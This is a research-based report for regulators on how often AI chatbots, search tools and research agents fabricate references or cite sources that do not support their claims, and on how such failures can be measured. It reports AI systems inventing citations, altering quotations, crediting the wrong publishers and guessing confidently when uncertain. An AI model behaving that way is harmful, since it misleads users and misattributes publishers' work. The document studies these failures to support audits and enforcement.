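- Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. They found 295 papers with at least one fabricated reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 alone accounted for 154.
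- Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07%. The rate was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years, so some of these errors predate ChatGPT.
- GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, published the results, and Ansari classified the 100 fabrications, which came from 53 papers. Ansari judged 66 to be complete inventions and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details.
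- Bienz and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2025 meetings of four supercomputing conferences. They found no untraceable or reworded titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers.

Most of these counts are probably too low. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or their own field's conferences. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that their software had passed and found no fakes, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%. That could mean some 16,000 missed fakes across 2.2 million references.

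These studies also can't show how often a chatbot invents references, because authors remove some of the fakes before they publish. Reviewers remove few of the rest. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv papers into journals, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

### What models produce when asked for references

Tests that directly ask a model for references avoid this filtering. In an early and widely cited test, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2024, Chelli and colleagues asked chatbots for studies that fitted the criteria of 11 systematic reviews. They found that 28.6% of GPT-4's references were fabricated. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier tests and notes that even when the paper was real, the DOI was right only 16–20% of the time.

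Newer models do better, but without search they still invent many references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked each model to supply the one reference missing from each of a set of passages from biomedical papers. The five models that came out in 2026 made up a reference in 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. The test may be unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, and some may have no obvious real source.

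Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all responses, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it supplied, 21.3% were fabricated. Anyone comparing models needs both fabrication rates, because a model can lower its rate across all responses by refusing more often.

Models were much better at naming a real paper than at listing its authors. When a reference led to a real paper, the journal was right 97.1% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the first author was typically correct and the model had made up the others.

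Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, again without search. They could verify 78.3% of the references when the model used little reasoning and 84.8% when it used more. With more reasoning, another 8.5% were possible matches and the remaining 6.8% had no acceptable match.

The only figures for newer models come from a different kind of test, in which *Octen-WebGR* (2026) had GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models write web addresses from memory. Of these addresses, 38–61% appeared in a pool of 349 million pages that search users had clicked. The rest are not necessarily false, because many real pages never get a click.

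Search should help, because the model can copy a reference instead of recalling it, but models with search still invent some references. Rao and colleagues tested ten systems, mostly chatbots with search, and classed 3–13% of each system's links as hallucinated. The highest rate was 13.3%, for a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent that wrote long research reports. OpenAI's equivalent agent had a rate of 3.5%, so long reports do not necessarily have a higher rate of hallucinated links. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems combine the addresses of pages they have retrieved into new, plausible-looking ones.

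Results for ChatGPT-5 depended on how many references the user requested. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version on questions about orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated. In cardiology, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh in a list. A test that requests only short lists could therefore understate how often a system fabricates references.

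Newer systems have since replaced all those tested with search, so current rates may well be lower. A regulator would need up-to-date figures before relying on any of these rates.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When fabrications are rare, even good software can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an enforcer checks 1,000 references, 10 of them fabricated, with software that detects 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of real references. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the fabrications and 19.8 of the 990 real references, so only about a third of its flags will be correct.

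The result depends heavily on how common fabrication is. With the same software and 1,000 references:

| Share of references fabricated | Fabrications flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 0.3% | 2.9 | 19.9 | 13% |

Flags are therefore fairly trustworthy for a model that cites from memory and invents a tenth of its references, but if a provider has nearly eliminated invented references, most of the flagged sources will be real.

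A false-alarm rate of 2% is also lower than that of any tool in Kim and colleagues' main test, where the rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. They calculate that if 2% of references were fabricated, only about 16% of the best independent tool's flags would be correct. Their own two-stage system, which passes only uncertain cases to a language model, caught 99% of faulty references with a 3.7% false-alarm rate. But they developed its first stage alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper bound on its performance.

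Studies of real papers show the same pattern:

| Study | Flagged by software | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 invalid references | 29% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 2,950 papers | 295 papers with a fabrication | 10% |
| Denny and colleagues | 464 references | 30 fabrications | 6% |

Xu and colleagues' software wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 references, but most of its flags were false alarms. Of the 2,530 references it flagged, 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources.

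The figure for computing education is low partly because Denny and colleagues required proof of false information and did not count incomplete references. Some apparent errors also came from the databases. At an earlier stage, the team examined 828 references with apparent author errors and found that in 229 cases the printed paper was correct and the publisher's record was wrong. One record gave the surname Chesñevar as "Ches nevar".

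Checking only the papers with the most flags saves work but misses most of the papers with fabrications. In Sakai and colleagues' study, 77% of papers with four or more flags contained a fabrication, compared with 5% of papers with one. Checking only those with four or more would have cut the number to read from 2,950 to 77, but would have found only 59 of the 295 papers with fabrications.

An enforcer who only wants to know a system's overall rate can correct for false alarms without checking every flag:

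fabricated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the software flagged 2.93% of references, so the formula gives a fabricated share of (2.93 − 2) ÷ (95 − 2), or 1%. This works only if the enforcer knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If that rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same flags would imply a fabricated share of less than 0.5%. The enforcer could measure the rate by running the software on references known to be real, ideally of the same kinds and ages as those the AI system cites.

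### How much software can settle alone

Software can safely clear most scholarly references. Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 references that their software had passed, and all were valid. The software left only about one reference in 870 for people to examine. Software can also prove some faults by itself, for example when a DOI leads to an article with a different title and different authors.

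People still have to judge the citations for which no match is found. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to check Xu and colleagues' 2,530 flags, reviewing each flag at least twice. If they worked full time, that is roughly an hour per flag. A regulator could check a few hundred flags this way, but not every answer a chatbot gives. Errors matter more when a flag can lead to a penalty. ICLR, another AI conference, rejected submissions to its 2026 meeting over confirmed fabrications, and Kim and colleagues note that it reported a significant false-positive rate for its checker.

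Language models cannot yet reliably replace these people. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing. Later models did much better in Kim and colleagues' test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of faulty references but wrongly flagged 16% of real ones. Many models also mistake recent papers for fabricated ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

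Specialised tools have weaknesses too. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five and found that misread references, incomplete records and gaps in database coverage limited all of them. Coverage matters even more for AI search, which often cites news stories, company pages and leaflets that scholarly databases do not list. Software can check whether the links to these sources work and whether the page titles match, but if a page is gone, there is no catalogue to check instead.

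Small errors are the most likely to go undetected. In Kim and colleagues' test, almost every model performed worst on titles that were a word or two off and on author lists taken from another paper. A provider could remove many invented links by testing them before showing an answer, but the remaining links could still lead to pages that do not support the text.

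## Checking that a source supports the statement

A database search can confirm that the hospital's leaflet exists, but somebody has to read it to find out that it contains nothing about how long the effect of grapefruit juice lasts. Researchers check whether sources support an answer in four steps: they split the answer into statements, match each statement to its citations, fetch the cited sources, and judge how fully each source supports the statement. Choices at every step change the result, so an enforcer has to settle them before measuring.

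A statement can pass this check and still be false, because the source may contain the same error. The source may also be a poor one. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats source quality as a separate question, which depends on factors such as how current the source is and which patients it covers.

Suppose the chatbot answers another question about simvastatin in four sentences, with six citations labelled A to F. The sources are again fictional.

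| Sentence in the answer | What each source backs | Do its sources together back all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grapefruit juice raises the level of simvastatin in the blood. | A: all of it. B: all of it. | Yes |
| 2. Too much simvastatin can cause muscle pain and, rarely, kidney damage. | C: the muscle pain only. D: the kidney damage only. | Yes |
| 3. The effect of one glass can last for more than a day. | E: none of it. | No |
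| 4. The juice barely affects pravastatin, a similar drug that patients also take once a day. | F: the effect of the juice only. | No |

### Splitting the answer and matching its citations

The simplest unit to check is the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used it in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* because there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim. They expected a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted statements about the system itself and questions to the user. A regulator could also exempt common knowledge, but it would then have to argue about what counts as common knowledge.

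Many sentences contain more than one claim. Sentence 4 fails as a whole, although source F supports half of it. If the checker splits sentences 2 and 4 into two claims each, the answer has six claims, and its sources support four of them. The supported share then rises from 50% to 67%, even though the answer hasn't changed.

Whole-sentence checking can also penalise a sound citation. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two sources, where one supports the whole sentence and the other supports only its second claim. A widely used formula marks the second source as redundant, though a careful writer might well have cited it.

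Splitting can leave a claim such as "Patients also take it once a day" without the name of the drug, and software can restore the wrong one. People and software may also pick out different claims. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happened in a comparison of experts with an automatic judge, which had to be repeated with the claims fixed in advance. A regulator and a provider would also need to fix the list of claims in advance, or they could end up disputing different lists.

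Matching citations to statements is hard because a link at the end of a paragraph might cover the whole paragraph or only its last sentence. Liu and colleagues assigned each citation to the sentence it appeared in. This rule is easy to apply but penalizes a system that cites once per paragraph.

When a sentence cites several sources, the checker has to consider them both individually and together. C and D each support only part of sentence 2, but together they support all of it. Liu and colleagues therefore asked their raters about each source and then about the whole set.

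Checking whether sources support statements takes a lot of reading. In 2024, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trains the assessors, let systems cite up to 20 passages per sentence. The budget allowed assessors to judge only the first passage cited for each sentence (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*). This shortcut is reasonable in research, but a provider that knew a regulator was using it could put its best source first.

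### Fetching the source as it stood

Researchers can keep sources from changing during a test by using a fixed collection of documents. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 for two of their three sets of questions. A regulator testing a live system has to save each cited page itself, as soon as possible after the answer appears. If it waits a week and then finds that the page doesn't support the statement, the provider can reply that the page did support it when the system read it.

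Some pages are hard to save. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had AI tools look for 102 articles about a weather pattern. OpenAI's Codex found 42 of them without a university library login and 82 with one, while Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 without and 79 with. One society's website also blocked Claude Code's automated requests, even for free articles, and one journal's older articles were available only as scanned images. An enforcer's software would run into the same obstacles.

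Sources that an enforcer cannot open need a separate category. Suppose it samples 100 citations, cannot open 20 of the sources, and finds that 8 of the other 80 do not support their statements. The failure rate is 10% among the sources it could read, but could be anywhere from 8% to 28% for the whole sample. Counting every unreadable source as a failure would penalise providers for citing paid journalism, even though the rule is meant partly to help publishers.

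The provider may still have the passage its system retrieved. According to *CiteGuard* (2025), automatic judges often need that passage, so their use is limited without it. A regulator could require providers to keep the passage for a few weeks. The regulator should also check the page itself, because the passage might describe the juice as harmless while the next paragraph says this applies only to other drugs.

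Long sources cause another error. In 43% of the studies that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, systems cited whole documents, and a checker may be tempted to read only the beginning. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that this shortcut makes the share of unsupported citations look several times higher than it is. (Their title uses "faithfulness" to mean support.)

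### Citation recall and citation precision

Most studies grade each source as giving full, partial or no support, depending on whether it backs all, some or none of the statement. Liu and colleagues grade a source that contradicts the whole statement as no support, the same as an irrelevant one. An enforcer would do better to record contradictions separately, because they are easier to prove and more likely to do harm.

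Two scores summarise the grades. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully backed by the sources cited for them:

citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ statements that need a source

Citation precision is the share of citations that help back the statement they are attached to:

citation precision = (citations giving full support + partial citations that count) ÷ all citations

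In Liu and colleagues' version, a partial citation counts only if the sources cited for the statement together support all of it and no single source does.

In the simvastatin answer, two of the four sentences (1 and 2) have full support, so recall is 50%. A and B each give full support, and C and D give full support together, so all four count toward precision. E gives no support, and F does not count because half of sentence 4 still has no source. Precision is therefore 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

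An enforcer needs both precision and recall. Researchers often combine them into a single figure called F1, which is 57% here, but that figure doesn't show which fault the provider has to fix. A system that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision, while one that cited only one sentence in ten, always correctly, would have perfect precision but 10% recall.

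For the UK rule, precision is a fair measure of whether Google attributes content "accurately". Recall is relevant to when Google must cite a source, which is still unsettled.

A rule that required "80% citation precision" would mean very little unless it gave the formula, because small changes to the formula can greatly change the score. If only full support counted, the precision of the simvastatin answer would be 33%. Under TREC's formula, which gives half a point for partial support, it would be 58%, or 50% if assessors read only the first source for each sentence. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a real test in which GPT-3.5's answers scored 39.5% for precision under one formula and 72.3% under another.

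These definitions are only a few years old. They are based on the "According to" test from Rashkin and colleagues' Attributable to Identified Sources framework. In April 2023, Liu and colleagues turned that test into the two scores and paid 34 people to apply them to four AI search engines.

A month later, Gao and colleagues automated the scores in a benchmark called ALCE. They used an entailment model, a fairly small language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. For recall, the model checks whether all the sources cited for a sentence together support it. For precision, ALCE discards a citation if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other sources still support the sentence without it. ALCE keeps source C because the other sources don't support the claim about muscle pain.

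### How reliable human raters are

*Large Language Model Sourcing*, a 2025 survey, still calls human evaluation the gold standard for nuanced judgments. But human evaluation is slow. Liu and colleagues' raters earned a dollar per answer and took about four minutes on each, including the time spent rating its fluency and usefulness.

Human raters also disagree with each other. Liu and colleagues had three people rate each of 250 answers, and any two of them gave the same verdict at least 82% of the time. That agreement is good for this kind of work, but two trained raters could still differ on up to 18% of verdicts.

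Thakur and colleagues found clear mistakes by TREC's assessors, who sometimes missed a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. At other times the assessors marked a statement as fully supported when the passage did not contain it, perhaps because they knew the subject and relied on memory. A pharmacist checking the hospital leaflet could easily make this second mistake, because the sentence about the juice is true.

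### SourceCheckup and the case for automatic judges

An automatic judge is a model that decides, in place of a person, whether a source supports a statement. One of the best-known uses is in SourceCheckup, a system for testing medical answers. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou describe it in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024).

SourceCheckup generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It asks a chatbot each question and collects the answer and its sources. It breaks the answer into statements, and GPT-4 checks each statement against the sources. The team tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

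To test GPT-4 as a judge, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and sources themselves. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but a consensus is easier to match than a single doctor's judgment because it reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

GPT-4 with web search did best of the five models, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not support. For Gemini Pro, which did worst, the figure was about 90%. Four of the five models also produced many links that did not work. GPT-4 with web search did worse on questions from Reddit, where only 30% of its responses were fully supported.

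Two of the errors show what the judge checked for. In one, GPT-4 with search wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but cited a source whose conclusion was the opposite. In the other, a model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, citing a source that covered only biphasic ones, which use lower currents.

The headline figure is a strict measure because one unsupported statement fails a whole response. About 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4 with search were unsupported. Longer answers are also more likely to fail. If 2% of statements fail independently of one another, about a third of 20-statement answers will contain a failure.

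SourceCheckup is lenient in another respect, because it accepts a statement if any source in the same response supports it, even if the link is next to a different sentence. That is fine for a patient willing to open every link, but a rule about credit needs a stricter test. If source A mentioned how long the effect of the juice lasts, sentence 3 would pass even though it credits the hospital.

All five models are now old, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest. The method is less dated, and many later studies also use a language model as the judge.

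### How often automatic judges agree with people

In the largest comparison, TREC's 2024 evaluation, NIST's assessors and GPT-4o graded the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages on a three-grade scale. They gave the same grade 56% of the time. The assessors found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. A regulator that counted only pairs with no support would therefore have reported almost twice as many using human assessors as using GPT-4o.

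On a further set of questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's grade before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise may reflect better judgments, but people also tend to go along with an answer they are shown. An enforcer that asks staff to review a model's verdicts should hide those verdicts until the staff have reached their own.

Thakur and colleagues then asked another person to re-judge 537 of the disagreements without seeing either grade. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third. One person's judgments are weak evidence, but they suggest that many of the disagreements came from the assessors' mistakes.

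Later studies, on narrower material, mostly report closer agreement:

- In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people and a DeepSeek model graded 70 medical claims, each paired with a word-for-word quotation. The model matched one person on 91% of the pairs and the other on 89%, while the two people matched each other on 91%.
- *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compared a judge with a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal research. Agreement was 0.82 on the kappa scale, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The test covered whether sources existed and applied to the case, as well as whether they were reported correctly.
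- *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on five kinds of judgment about citations in AI search. Its kappa against the majority of three people ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

A checker is less likely to miss something in a short quotation than in a full web page, which probably explains part of the improvement. Agreement was lower in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, where 15 researchers checked 80 claims from long AI-written reports and agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. The judge was more lenient than the researchers in 85% of the disagreements. Agreement rose to 75% after the team removed one system whose claims were hard to interpret, so vague claims accounted for some of the disagreement.

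Automatic judges do much better at comparing whole systems. In 2024, GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the TREC systems in similar orders despite disagreeing on many sentences, because many errors cancel out in an average. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose scores correlated closely with the assessors' for whole systems but much less closely on individual questions. A regulator could reasonably use such a judge to see which provider is doing worse, or whether one is improving, but not to prove that a particular citation is bad.

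### Why the choice of judge can decide the result

Ranking systems is easier than measuring how often one of them fails. Goo and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on the same AI-written scientific answers. The most lenient found about 3% of citations unsupported, and the strictest found up to about 18%. If a regulator allowed at most 10% of citations to be unsupported, the same provider would pass or fail depending on which checker the regulator chose.

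They also tested the checkers on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled. Three of the results show how differently the checkers draw the line:

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attribution | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

After Goo and colleagues adjusted for strictness, the three were about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. The large commercial model had no clear advantage over the small one.

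GPT-4o was too strict in this test, but at TREC it was more lenient than the assessors, so a judge's bias depends on the material and the instructions as well as on the model. Error rates also do not carry over from one kind of material to another. The entailment model rejected 75% of the supported claims in this test. If it had rejected supported claims at that rate in the AI-written answers, it would have flagged far more than 18% of their citations. As with the software that checks references, an enforcer has to measure a judge's errors on the kind of material it plans to check.

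Averaging the checkers' results would not solve the problem, because they flag different citations. When one of three checkers marked a citation as unsupported, another marked it as supported 60–80% of the time.

### Where judges go wrong

Partial support causes the most trouble. At TREC, the assessors found no support in 15% of all pairs where GPT-4o found partial support. GPT-4o tended to give some credit to passages on the right topic, even if nothing in them backed the sentence. It could also overlook the end of a sentence, where models often add unsupported details.

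Unsupported citations are also hardest to catch when the cited page is on the right topic. Goo and colleagues set a checker to catch 90% of unsupported citations, using unrelated passages from the same papers as examples. At the same setting, the checker caught only 37% of claims that people had labelled unsupported and whose cited passage was on topic. The hospital leaflet is this second kind of failure. A provider that reports a 90% catch rate should therefore have to explain what kind of bad citations it tested.

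Statements that combine several sources are hard to check. The checker has to read the sources together, but Thakur and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o judged better with one passage at a time. *ALiiCE* points out that several passages joined together can exceed the length an entailment model can read, so some of the evidence may be cut off. Some statements also need an inference that no source makes. If one page gives a drug's price in 2020 and another gives its price in 2025, "the price has doubled" may follow from the two, but people can disagree on whether that counts as something the sources say.

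A number in a source can match the one in a statement but refer to something else. If the defibrillator source had mentioned 360 joules for a biphasic machine, a checker that looked for the number could have passed the citation. Matching words is no safer, because in Goo and colleagues' data, passages that refuted a claim shared almost as much vocabulary with it as passages that supported it. An average agreement score can hide these weaknesses, so a regulator should test its judge separately on doses, dates and amounts.

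### What disagreement means for a finding of breach

A citation is a poor basis for a penalty if two careful readers disagree about whether the page supports the sentence, because the provider could call the reader who thinks it does as a witness. But readers disagree mainly about partial support, and many failures are clear. For example, a leaflet that never mentions how long an effect lasts does not support a claim about its duration.

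When raters disagree about whether sources support the statements citing them, a regulator can report the failure rate as a range. Suppose two trained raters independently check 400 citations. They agree that 30 have no support and disagree about another 40. If the citations they both passed are sound, the failure rate is between 7.5% and 17.5%. The provider would fail a 5% limit and meet a 20% limit however the disputed citations were resolved. The regulator needs a third rater only if the limit falls within the range, and it should then expect a challenge.

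The definition of failure can matter more than the choice of rater. TREC's assessors found no support in 35% of pairs, but less than full support in 59%. A rule needs to specify which of these counts as failure. A complete lack of support or a contradiction is a safer basis for a sanction, because it leaves less room for argument. When support is partial, the regulator would do better to ask the provider for an explanation, at least until the regulator has published examples of what it will accept.

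The regulator should also show the provider the list of alleged failures before making any finding. The provider can easily prove support by pointing to the sentence in the saved page, which would catch the raters' most common oversight, missing a supporting sentence. If the provider cannot find one either, this supports the regulator's case much more strongly than any agreement score.

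## Error rates found in AI assistants and research tools

Audits of AI products have found anything from no errors to serious problems in three-quarters of answers. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the auditors asked and counted, so the figures mean little without a description of the methods.

### News and search

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could trace a passage to the article it came from. The test, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, used ten articles from each of 20 publishers. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave eight tools an excerpt from each article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

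The tools tended to guess when they should have declined to answer, and some invented links, even though an ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original within the first three results. Paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. Licensing content to AI companies did not guarantee publishers accurate citations.

Some tools cited a syndicated or copied version of the article. A copy passes the support test because it contains the same words, but the wrong site gets the credit and the visitors. To protect publishers, an enforcer would also have to check where the article first appeared.

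The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a broader test with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists put 30 real audience questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and the separation of fact from opinion.

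Of the 2,709 answers rated, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited source did not support, answers with no sources, and statements about sources that were wrong or impossible to check.

Gemini did far worse than the others. It had a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers. It had a significant sourcing issue in 72%, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, in 18–22% of answers. Gemini often named a source without linking to it. In one answer it credited several claims to CBC News, the Canadian broadcaster, but none of its five links went to CBC.

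The wording of the questions may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing errors. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without finding anything it had published. Few users phrase their questions that way, so the 72% figure may overstate how often Gemini makes sourcing errors in ordinary use.

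The journalists also checked quotations and found significant problems with their accuracy in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote. Asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that appeared in none of its sources and altered a third. Errors like these are well suited to enforcement because an enforcer only has to check whether the quoted words appear in the source, not judge how far the source supports a paraphrase.

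The raters knew the subject, but they worked for the broadcasters whose content the assistants used. A regulator would need raters with no stake in the result.

The audit most directly relevant to the UK rule covers Google's AI Overviews. The AI company Oumi ran it for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi ran the test in October, when Google used Gemini 2, and again in February, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. About nine in ten answers were correct. But in February, 56% of the correct answers were "ungrounded", which the New York Times' *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* defines as linking to websites that did not completely support the information.

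By these figures, about half of all the answers in the February round were right but not fully backed by their links. The headline of Oumi's own account, Webb's *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (2026), overstates this, because a true answer with a partly supporting source is a much smaller fault than a false one. Google said the study had "serious holes". The test was also strict, since a page that backed most of an answer still counted as a failure, and SimpleQA's questions are not typical of what people search for. The results predate the UK duty and so can't show a breach of it, but they give the CMA a specific figure to ask Google about.

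Two tests of chatbots published in late August 2026 had very different results. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published articles about the claims. Two days later, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

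Both results can be true, because the two organisations asked about different falsehoods. Their headline findings concern whether the answers were right and provide little evidence about the citations. Full Fact's result shows, however, that publishing a correction does not ensure that chatbots will use it.

### Research agents

Deep research agents run many searches, then write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models by running each in a research agent on questions drawn from a set of 130. For each citation in a sentence, they scored whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it backed the facts in the sentence.

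For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were on topic. But the pages supported the facts they were cited for only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, yet fewer than half of its citations supported the text. A provider that published only its rate of working links could therefore make its citations look more reliable than they are.

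Two of the models cited sources less accurately when they were allowed to search more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, while link and relevance scores stayed above 92%. An audit that used only quick questions would miss this decline. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different sources when combining a lot of material.

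These support scores may be too low. An automatic judge assigned them, and it failed a sentence whenever its assessment of the facts was uncertain. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to every uncited sentence before it, so a source cited only for the last sentence could cause several failures. The researchers built the agent themselves, so the scores describe the models more than the research products that companies sell.

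Newer models did much better when given the full documents. Al Kalbani and colleagues had AI tools search for 102 articles about a weather pattern. They also gave three tools the full text of all 102 and asked for a supporting quotation from each article, with its page number. A separate program then checked whether each quotation appeared in its article.

| Tool | Quotations given | Word for word | Word for word and on the page named |
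|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 5 | 101 | 101 | 98 |
| NotebookLM, with Gemini 3.5 | 101 | 94 | 42 |

NotebookLM is a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads. Its seven altered quotations dropped or changed words without marking the change. When the tools then wrote a literature review, NotebookLM used only two direct quotations, and both were faulty. One had the wrong page number, and the other credited a published article with a sentence from a referee's comment on the manuscript. An attribution rule is meant to prevent this second kind of error, in which real words are credited to the wrong person.

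The researchers found no invented references in the reviews or in the five searches they scored, although some citations had the wrong title or page. They excluded a NotebookLM search because it had used the answer key. That search produced one invented article.

All three tools quoted the articles perfectly but often misclassified them. They correctly identified the 18 articles that discussed the weather pattern in depth, but they also put many of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing into the same group, from 40% for Claude Code to 79% for Codex. A researcher who relied on the tools would overestimate how much had been written on the subject.

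The conditions were also favourable, because the tools could not search the web and the instructions required exact wording. The result shows that current systems can quote accurately from documents they have, but it does not show that they do so in everyday use.

### Legal and medical tools

Legal research companies sell AI tools that retrieve real cases and statutes, and some have marketed them as free of hallucinations. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes how Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools, from vendors including Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. They registered their study plan in advance. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, while a separate study found a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models. Retrieval appears to reduce hallucinations substantially but not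 eliminate them.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools that survey the law across US states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a particular state lets people claim benefits while starting a business. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with 50% for answering yes to every question.

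These figures measure the accuracy of answers, not citations, and they may be unfair to the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut background that they gave the other tools. The answer key, which came from lawyers at the US Department of Labor, also had gaps. When the researchers checked the apparent mistakes of a third tool, STARA, many turned out to be provisions the lawyers had missed. Counting these as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers, who included some of STARA's developers, did not recheck the commercial tools' mistakes in the same way. A regulator that scores a provider against an answer key should expect the provider to look for errors in the key.

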